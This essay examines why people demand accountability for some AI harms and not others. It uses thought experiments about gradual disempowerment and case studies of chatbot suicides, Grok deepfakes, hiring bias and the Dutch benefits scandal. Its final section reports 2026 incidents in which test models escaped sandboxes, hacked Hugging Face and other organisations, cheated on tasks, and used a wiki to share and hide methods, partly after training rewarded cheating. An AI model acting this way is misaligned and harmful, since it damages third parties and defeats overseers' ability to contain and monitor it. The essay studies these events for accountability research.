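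"Unjust" and "morally wrong" are so close in meaning that asking about both may be asking the same question twice. The second study is less open to this criticism because Kürthy and Sousa changed facts in the stories, such as how hard the employees had worked. A defender of the dyadic theory could also reply that the theory requires a norm violation, and the boxer and Jen violate no norm. Either way, an agent and a suffering patient are not enough to make people see a wrong. An office worker who loses a job to software may suffer badly, but whether others demand accountability from the employer probably depends on whether they think the bargain was fair.

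### Jack, Jill and the bicycle

In *Reason in a Dark Time* (2014), the philosopher Dale Jamieson used a series of invented cases to explain why people find it hard to see climate change as a wrong. The first is an ordinary theft. Each of the next four removes some feature of that theft, and the last removes nearly all of them.

| Version | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Jack steals Jill's bicycle | Nothing |
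| Jack and many strangers, acting independently, each take one part of Jill's bicycle | A single agent who causes the whole loss |
| Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's | A victim with a substantial loss |
| Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, and this leads to the loss of Jill's on another continent | Closeness in space, and the intention to take it |
| Jack uses up materials for making bicycles centuries before Jill is born, so she can never have one | Closeness in time, the intention, and a victim who exists when he acts |
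| Jack and many strangers, acting independently, set off events that stop many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles | All of these |

In Jamieson's series of examples, nobody doubts that Jack is wrong to steal a bicycle. In the last version, which resembles climate change, many people are unsure whether he has done anything wrong, though far more people go without bicycles. The series is a demonstration, not an experiment, and some versions remove several features of the theft at once. If people stop blaming Jack when he orders a used bicycle, they may be responding to the distance or to his innocent purpose.

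A similar series for AI could start with Marta, the woman with epilepsy. Suppose Viktor, an engineer at the chatbot company, hates her. He instructs the chatbot to talk her out of taking her tablets, and she has a serious seizure. This deliberate attack on one person fits the template about as well as a theft or an assault does.

In another version of the case, Viktor has nothing against Marta. He makes the chatbot more agreeable so that people will use it for longer, knowing that she will stop taking her tablets as a result. Judging by how people responded to Knobe's chairman, who did not care about the environment, most would still say that Viktor harmed her intentionally.

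The next version replaces Viktor with forty teams, each of which makes the chatbot a little more agreeable. No single change would have affected Marta, and none of the teams foresees the result, as might easily happen in a large company. Readers would have trouble choosing an engineer to blame, but they could still blame the company, because people readily see a company as an agent.

The next version of the example replaces Marta with the chatbot's millions of users. Some of them stop taking their medicines, and the number of seizures rises too slightly for anyone to work out which ones the chatbot caused. People are still physically injured, but nobody can identify the victims.

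In a further variation of the case, no one is injured either. People ask the chatbot which job to take, whom to trust and how to vote, and it generally gives reasonable advice. After some years, few of them could make these decisions without it. Some observers would call this a harm, but many users would call it a convenience.

In the final case, the change happens over 30 years and across thousands of organisations. Companies, ministries and courts hand decisions to AI systems from many suppliers, and each handover saves money and works as intended. By the end, voters and officials can no longer change the policies that matter to them. Some researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. It is the largest loss in the series, but it has almost none of the features of a typical wrong.

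The order of the steps is somewhat arbitrary, so it does not show which feature matters most, but the steps do suggest a limit to completion. People supply a missing culprit when they see someone suffering, and a missing victim when they see someone do wrong. In the 30-year version they see neither suffering nor wrongdoing, so they have nothing to complete. If a leaked memo showed that one supplier had planned to make ministries dependent on its systems, people would then have an agent, and might even exaggerate its part in what happened.

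An AI system that deceives its developers seems to break a norm on purpose, even if nobody gets hurt. Dyadic completion, the tendency to infer a victim when an act seems wrong, implies that people will quickly think of possible victims. If so, people should recognize a sudden escape from human control as a wrong much more easily than a slow loss of control, regardless of which is more dangerous.

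### Small contributions

The 40 teams raise a philosophical question as well as a psychological one, because it is not obvious that any of them has done wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but together they took the victim from mild to severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

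The torturers are clearly still doing wrong. Parfit argues that people should ask whether their act belongs to a set of acts that together will harm someone, as well as whether it will harm someone by itself. Shelly Kagan later questioned whether the case is possible as described. If a victim reports on the pain after every turn, the report has to change at some point, so at least one turn must make a noticeable difference. Each torturer therefore risks making that difference, which is also wrong.

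People would probably condemn Parfit's torturers even without this argument, because the torturers know what the buttons do and press them anyway. The 40 teams do not know what their changes will do together, so for them Parfit's question becomes one about an omission, namely whether they ought to have found out.

### Omissions and distance

People tend to judge a harm less severely if someone allowed it than if someone caused it. In 1991, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people about a tennis player who knows that a dish will make his opponent ill. In one version he recommends the dish, and in another he keeps quiet while his opponent orders it. His aim is the same in both, but many people thought keeping quiet was less immoral. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2020 with 313 people. Participants again judged keeping quiet less harshly, by nearly half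 a standard deviation, and they saw the recommendation as more intentional and more clearly a cause of the illness. These results fit the dyadic theory, in which a harm seems worse when people can easily see the link between agent and patient.

Many of the accusations critics make against AI companies concern omissions, such as failing to test a model or to withdraw it. People may show a company little leniency for an omission when its duty to act is obvious. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer that had not tested its system adequately more than the AI system that chose to rob the bank. Most people probably think a developer has a duty to test its product, whereas the tennis player has no special responsibility for his opponent's meals.

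A company can also receive less blame when it causes harm through someone else. People usually blame a bartender less for serving a drunk customer who then kills someone on the road than for poisoning someone directly. Neeru Paharia and colleagues (2009) studied reactions to a drug company that wants to charge more for a medicine and can either raise the price itself or sell the drug to another firm that would raise it. People who read about only one plan were more forgiving of the company if it used another firm. When people compared the two plans side by side, the difference disappeared. So a company that causes harm through its customers or suppliers may escape some of the blame only until someone compares this with causing the harm directly, which a journalist or lawyer can easily do.

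## How private judgements become public demands

Ana may be furious about her missed appointment and tell nobody except her sons. The hospital will not have to explain anything unless somebody complains, however harshly she judges it. Most experiments on blame end with a rating, so they cannot show how often an angry person makes a demand, or whether anyone listens.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

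*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes the steps by which an injury becomes a dispute. In "naming", people recognise that something has injured them. In "blaming", they decide that another person or an organisation was at fault and that something could be done about it. In "claiming", they ask that party for a remedy. If that party refuses or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

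Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they came to see their condition as a problem. Until then, the manufacturers had no complaints to answer because the workers did not think of their condition as an injury.

Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the rest drop out early. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that what people first perceive as an injury affects the amount of disputing in a society more than any later decision does. This is difficult to test because unnoticed injuries are hard to count. A researcher who asks workers about their breathing, for example, may cause them to notice their symptoms.

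In this account, people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or to complain about it, and they are more likely to do both if someone else seems to have caused it on purpose. But many other influences have nothing to do with the harm itself. Lawyers talk some consumers out of good complaints because the sums are small or the shop might become a client. People are also more likely to get a collective response if their friends and colleagues all know one another.

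A woman said on Chicago television that she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her over a traffic offence, and hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. They had now seen someone treat such a search as an injury and win, though the searches they had been through were no worse than before the broadcast.

Institutions can also change what people ask for. The victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts usually award only money for unintentional injuries, so the victims demand payment instead. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or refer to the framework, found the surrounding institutions and audiences particularly important. The main criticism of the framework is that people go back and forth between the steps instead of taking them in order.

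### Stories about causes

An injured person can make a claim alone, but a new law or a public inquiry requires many people to agree on what went wrong. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, Stone (2022, first published in 1989) argued that a bad situation becomes a political problem only when people come to believe that human action causes it and could change it. She sorted explanations into four kinds by whether anyone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists them as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent.

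The cause was accidental if a power cut deleted Ana's appointment, and intentional if a manager removed her to free a slot. It was inadvertent if the hospital bought the software in good faith and never noticed that it confused patients with similar names. It was mechanical if people used something with no will of its own to carry out their purpose. For example, the manager might have set the software to remove whichever patients were worsening the waiting-time figures, without ever making a decision about Ana.

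Stone's main point was that people fight over these descriptions. The injured argue that the harm resulted from intent or carelessness, and the accused argue that it was an accident or someone else's fault. She thought explanations involving a complex system do badly in this contest because with them there is nobody to take responsibility and no obvious place to intervene. The gradual handover of decisions to AI systems over 30 years would have this problem.

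In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigns tend to succeed on two kinds of issue, bodily harm to vulnerable individuals and legal equality of opportunity. Campaigns about bodily harm work best when there is what *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise* describes as a short and clear causal chain between the perpetrator and the victim. For example, activists could persuade people that the World Bank was responsible for damage from a dam it had funded. They had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because its loan conditions affected prices only through a long series of decisions by others.

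In another example, according to notes on the book at adambrown.info, women's networks grew rapidly once they took up violence against women as a human rights issue, after earlier campaigns on suffrage, discrimination and equality had failed to produce such growth.

Campaigners work hard to make a causal chain look short, so its clarity may be partly a result of their success, rather than a cause of it as Keck and Sikkink suggest. The link between smoking and lung cancer seems obvious now, but epidemiologists took decades to establish it, and cigarette companies disputed it for much of that time.

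### A person or a trend

Journalists can tell the same story through one person or through figures. Shanto Iyengar had found that a story about one poor person can weaken support for welfare. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he called reports about one person "episodic" and reports based on figures "thematic". He showed Long Island residents recorded television news that differed in a single report, then asked them what caused the problem and what would solve it. Episodic reports on poverty led viewers to blame the poor more and the economy or government policy less. The framing made little difference for unemployment, which viewers blamed on society in either case.

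Iyengar's findings seem to contradict Keck and Sikkink, whose argument implies that a story about one vulnerable individual should make people demand more of institutions. Both could be right if the effect depends on who else appears in the story. A report on a poor mother usually has no culprit, so viewers who want to explain her poverty can find the cause only in her. If the report described an employer who had stolen her wages, they could blame the employer instead. On this reading, Iyengar's findings apply to stories about a victim alone, and Keck and Sikkink's argument applies to stories in which somebody hurts the victim.

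Sympathy for someone harmed by a policy does not guarantee opposition to it, even when the policy is clearly at fault. In *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, Kimberly Gross (2008) gave people newspaper columns opposing mandatory prison sentences for drug offences. A column about one woman serving such a sentence aroused more sympathy than a general argument, but the general argument was more persuasive overall.

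### Four cases

The following cases differ in whether people could see a victim, a culprit and a connection between them. Delay is the time between the harm and the first major official response.

| | Victims | Apparent culprit | Causal chain | Delay | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides after chatbot conversations | Named teenagers | The chatbot and its maker | Short but disputed | 20 months from the first death to a California law | Settlements, new laws, suits by nine states |
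| Grok's sexualised images | Recognisable women and children | Users, xAI and X | One request, one image | Weeks | Investigations and a European ban |
| Automated hiring bias | Applicants who seldom know what rejected them | Employers and software companies | Long and hidden | Suit filed in 2023, no trial yet | A few laws, continuing litigation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Families ordered to repay large sums | The tax authority | Hidden in official files | More than six years | A government's resignation, compensation |

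### Two teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and cut him off from the people he loved.

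In both cases, parents could do the naming, blaming and claiming that their child no longer could, and they had a written record of the conversations. The two sides in the Raine case told different causal stories, much as Stone would have predicted. Fortune (2025) quotes the family's lawyer as saying that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. This account attributes a boy's private conversations to a business decision. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

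No court has yet decided who is right, and the causal question is hard, but the demands for accountability have already reached lawmakers. Garcia and Raine's father both testified before a United States Senate committee in September 2025. The following month, California passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue.

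In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle with several families. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. So the case that started the wave of lawsuits ended without any finding about what the chatbot had done.

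The cases against OpenAI have multiplied. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order consolidating twelve of them. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine's among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the cases. Over two days in October, OpenAI faced 13 new complaints, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June.

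*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines these complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and their examples mostly concern physical injury and children. The suits also include harms that would be unlikely to prompt a lawsuit by themselves, such as damage to critical thinking and agents acting against their users' intentions. After one of the 2026 escapes from testing, Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Once a company is being sued over a legible harm, lawyers can apparently add less legible harms to the case.

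Lawyers also had a model to copy. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims repeat those that states had made against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and settled in August. Tech Justice Law (2026), which has brought many of the private suits, opened its October announcement with a parent's complaint that because OpenAI may talk to children, the parent could no longer talk to theirs. The complaint contains a vulnerable victim, a culprit and a very short causal chain.

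In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed, so it gives no particular family grounds for a claim.

### Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that Grok turned ordinary photos posted online into sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. This figure is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign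 group, extrapolated from a sample.

The response was much faster than in the other cases. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission began its own investigation.

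X tried to direct the blame to its users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This was partly fair, because each image began with a user's request. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people put most of the blame on whoever had chosen the crime. Yet regulators pursued the company, partly because British and European law already required large platforms to prevent such material from spreading.

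People had been making sexual deepfakes since 2017, years before Grok did. The earlier victims were just as recognisable and the culprits clearly acted on purpose, yet the United States did not pass a federal law against publishing the images until May 2025. An identified victim and an intentional agent were therefore not enough to bring quick action. Most of the earlier images came from scattered users of obscure programs, while Grok's came from one product with a famous owner and appeared in public on the same platform. Having a single company within reach of a regulator seems to have helped in Grok's case, although the number of images had also grown enormously.

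Stopping the harm has taken longer than condemning it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available despite xAI's promises. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. A month later, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation. The European Union's ban on AI tools for "nudifying" people took effect in early December. Public demand can quickly produce a new law while an investigation under an existing one continues. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or needed to enforce the ones it had.

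### A rejection nobody can explain

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

Unlike the Raines, Mobley has no record of what the software did to him. A rejected applicant usually gets an email or hears nothing, and the same email might follow from a biased score, a fair score or a recruiter who never looked at a score. Many applicants probably assume someone better got the job. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, they may not even name the injury.

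American law partly makes up for this, because Mobley can claim "disparate impact", which requires no proof of prejudice. The court can also help find other victims. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of a group. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, this let Mobley notify people in a similar position and invite them to join. More than 15,000 did. Few of them could have found each other any other way, whereas the women in Chicago could learn about each other from television.

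The case has moved forward slowly since then. In June 2026, Lin allowed nationwide claims under California law (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants could bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger groups, and BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) presents the lawsuit as a test of whether AI hiring companies can be held responsible at all.

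Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also points out that plaintiffs reported the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

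These are one side's arguments, and Lin will not hear them until 9 March 2027. The similar accounts from both sets of employers show how hard it is to connect a statistical harm to the people who suffered it. The accounts do not show that the software was fair, because a bias could raise the rate of rejection without making any single rejection look different. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it.

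Lawmakers have sometimes acted on hiring bias without a well-known victim. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their tools fell under it, so some employers without a published audit may have complied. Still, few applicants would notice a missing audit and complain about it.

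### How the Dutch scandal came to light

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that statistical harms stay abstract. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded money back from them over small errors. A parent who could not prove one payment might have to repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children.

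A self-learning model contributed to this. From 2013, the authority used it to choose which applications officials should check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not learn why an application had received a high score. The model therefore raised the risk of an investigation for a whole group of people, none of whom could know whether it had affected them.

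A wrong that was much easier to recognise had helped to create this system. In 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then disappear with the money. The reported fraud had intentional culprits and an obvious loss, and politicians demanded a tougher approach. The tax authority set up a team to pursue organised abuse. In 2014 that team stopped the allowances of about 300 families, most of them with a migrant background, who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven.

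Many parents first thought they had made a mistake in their paperwork. Felstiner and colleagues expected this kind of self-blame to prevent complaints. But the Eindhoven families used the same agency and soon shared a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency. She could see that the authority had treated them all the same way, which no family could have known from its own letters alone.

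Even so, it took years for anyone in power to act. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the parents deserved compensation. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and her memo did not become public until 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families in August 2017. From 2018, journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein published a stream of leaked and official documents, while members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking ministers about them. The responsible junior minister resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* a year later, and the whole government resigned in January 2021, more than six years after the Eindhoven families lost their allowances.

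The statistical side of the scandal became clear late. In July 2020, when the ruined families had already been in the news for two years, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the risk model. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The Dutch case is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because each family knew that it had lost a particular sum and which office was demanding it. People discovered the wider pattern only by comparing individual cases. The scandal suggests that a statistical harm can become a national scandal if it also ruins people who can find each other, and if officials have left documents explaining why. Mobley's fellow applicants have found each other, but a job they never got is a much less visible loss than a debt of €40,000.

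Accountability remained incomplete. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges, partly because the tax authority was immune as an organ of the state. Mark Rutte, who had resigned as prime minister, won the next election and stayed in office until 2024. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many waited years for full compensation. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch fraud policy more widely, concluded that the state had been blind to people and to the law.

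### What could explain the difference instead

These four cases are well known because people acted on them, which makes them poor evidence for any general rule. A fair test would also include teenagers who died after talking to a chatbot and whose parents never sued, and benefit systems that ruined families but got no press coverage. There may be many such cases, but they are hard to find without a lawsuit or a news report.

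The cases also differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the outcome as well as the psychology does. The Raines had an experienced lawyer and could sue under existing product liability law. Sexual images of children were illegal long before Grok existed, and Grok's owner is one of the most famous people in the world. The Dutch families had the support of two persistent members of parliament. A victim's youth may also matter more because it makes the family persist than because it wins the sympathy of strangers.

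There is little systematic evidence on AI failures. *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hilda Hadan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 202 incidents involving privacy and ethics and found that few had led to legal action. The study was descriptive and did not set out to test whether a named victim or an apparent intention made a sanction more likely. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news reports, so incidents that journalists ignore rarely get into it.

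In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Disasters that happened during the Olympic Games got less television coverage in the United States and were less likely to receive American relief. The Olympics did not make the victims any less sympathetic, so this is good evidence that competition for attention has an effect of its own. Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Nobody intends a volcanic eruption, so intention cannot explain that gap. A more likely explanation is that an eruption is sudden and makes better pictures, while people in a famine die over many months.

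A similar study of AI would need a list of incidents compiled from sources other than the news. One exists for automated driving, because since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving their automated systems, including crashes that no journalist noticed. Researchers could record whether each crash injured anyone, whether the company seemed to have hidden anything and what else was in the news that day, and test which of these best predicted coverage and penalties.

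## The 2026 incidents of AI systems escaping tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's computers. Over the next two months similar incidents came to light at Anthropic, on a German website and on several governments' sites. These incidents are a chance to check whether the explanation from moral psychology holds outside the laboratory.

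The explanation makes no single prediction about these incidents. Each had an identified victim, but the victims were mostly companies, websites and public agencies, which people find hard to pity. The models left written notes about what they were doing, so they could easily look like intentional agents, and breaking into someone's computer is a familiar crime. The incidents should have led to demands for accountability if an apparent culprit and a familiar wrong are enough, but not if people first need to see a person suffer.

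| | Victim | Damage | Apparent agent | Humans who could be blamed | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A company that hosts AI models | Intrusion on dozens of servers, some internal data exposed | Several OpenAI models working together | OpenAI staff who set up and monitored the tests | Bills, letters from Congress and state governments, a Senate inquiry |
| Anthropic's tests | Three unnamed organisations | Stolen login details, access to several hundred database rows | Three Claude models in separate tests | Anthropic and its testing partner | A letter from House Democrats |
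| German wiki | A dormant website and its moderator | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | A swarm of OpenAI agents | OpenAI officials who kept quiet about it | A senator's letter, a report to the European Commission |
| Government sites | American and Australian agencies | Mostly access to public data | OpenAI agents | OpenAI staff | An Australian forensic investigation |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. For the test, it switched off some of their usual safeguards and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

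The damage was limited, and nobody was hurt. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, fully controlled at least one, and accessed some internal data. They also used four accounts on other services and compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI lost control of the models for about a week because it did not know what they were doing, but it could stop them once it found out.

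For five days the public knew about the break-in but not about OpenAI's part in it. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The bills and letters came after OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The announcement did not change the harm to Hugging Face, which suggests that politicians were responding more to who was responsible than to the harm itself. The comparison is weak, though, because five days is a short time and the announcement also revealed that the attacker had escaped from OpenAI's own test.

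The models' notes resemble the log entry in which Ana's scheduling system set out its plan to drop her. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, includes a note in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Another agent held back until a third told it to go ahead. Some refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

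OpenAI's own explanation points to decisions people made. The company found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the models more inclined to cheat in the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

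An internal team had also noticed warning signs in late May. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post used "should" instead of "could". Under Malle and colleagues' account of blame for unintentional harm, OpenAI admitted only a capacity to prevent the harm when it wrote "could", but also an obligation to prevent it when it wrote "should". OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", but did not apologize.

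Hugging Face did not demand accountability, at least in public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation on the day of the announcement. He also said the incident supported the company's long-held view that AI safety requires openness. An individual would probably have called a lawyer, but a company has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a powerful firm in its own industry. OpenAI was also giving Hugging Face's staff special access to its models to improve their defences. By September, according to Reuters, the chip company Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, so it was not an especially sympathetic victim.

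### Three organisations without names

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the testing environment. In the most serious case, a model took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. Another model published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The remaining model broke into a company's application but stopped on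 its own after concluding that the target was real.

A model in this position is somewhat like an actor who fires a gun that the props department has loaded by mistake. Most people would blame whoever loaded the gun, not the actor. The comparison fails for the model that reached the database, because in all four of its runs it eventually identified the system as real and carried on. Cushman's experiments suggest that people would judge those four runs considerably more harshly than the others.

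Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. On this view, the blame falls on people at Anthropic and Irregular. The view also suits Anthropic commercially, since customers may forgive a faulty test more easily than a faulty product. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it did not apologise to the three organisations and described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice in which staff work out what went wrong without blaming individuals.

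The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusion, so they could not have complained before it contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not identify the three, so journalists could not easily ask them what they thought. Marta's family would have her chat logs, but in this case the company that caused the harm held nearly all the evidence.

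On 10 August, a coalition of House Democrats sent letters to both Anthropic and OpenAI asking them to explain the escapes and calling for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). OpenAI seems to have drawn more demands after that. This could be because its victim was named, because its models had not been told they were in a harmless simulation, or because Anthropic had found the problem itself. More of OpenAI's incidents also kept coming to light, so comparing the two companies cannot show which of these factors mattered.

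### A wiki that nobody was using

The German incident did the least damage in proportion to the attention it received. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used it to share ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backup copies.

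One security researcher thought the agents had also tried to hack the site, but OpenAI disputed this. Even if he was right, the harm was mostly that a moderator lost some time. The moderator may well have taken the pages for ordinary spam. The pages became a scandal only after outside researchers found them in late August and connected them to OpenAI.

Many people saw the incident as serious because of the alleged concealment. Sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. They also said that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. People can understand an alleged cover-up without a theory of machine intention, because the suspects are human and would have known what they were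 doing.

OpenAI explained why it treated the two cases differently. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, it considered the Hugging Face break-in a security incident because it had affected the security of other parties. It considered the wiki case an example of misalignment, similar to behaviour it had already disclosed. The OECD similarly reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. But a company that follows this rule will tell the public least about failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and those may be the most useful warnings.

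Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company but would not say when. OpenAI promised to publish a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour.

### Government websites

Within days, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) listed more sites, including one run by the FBI and a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. The researchers said that on the FBI site the agents had only got round restrictions on automated access to a database of public crime statistics, which makes the incident less alarming than it sounds. The teacher comes closest to being an individual victim in any of these incidents, but the agents made only about 30 edits to the wiki.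 According to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), the wider activity did not amount to hacking.

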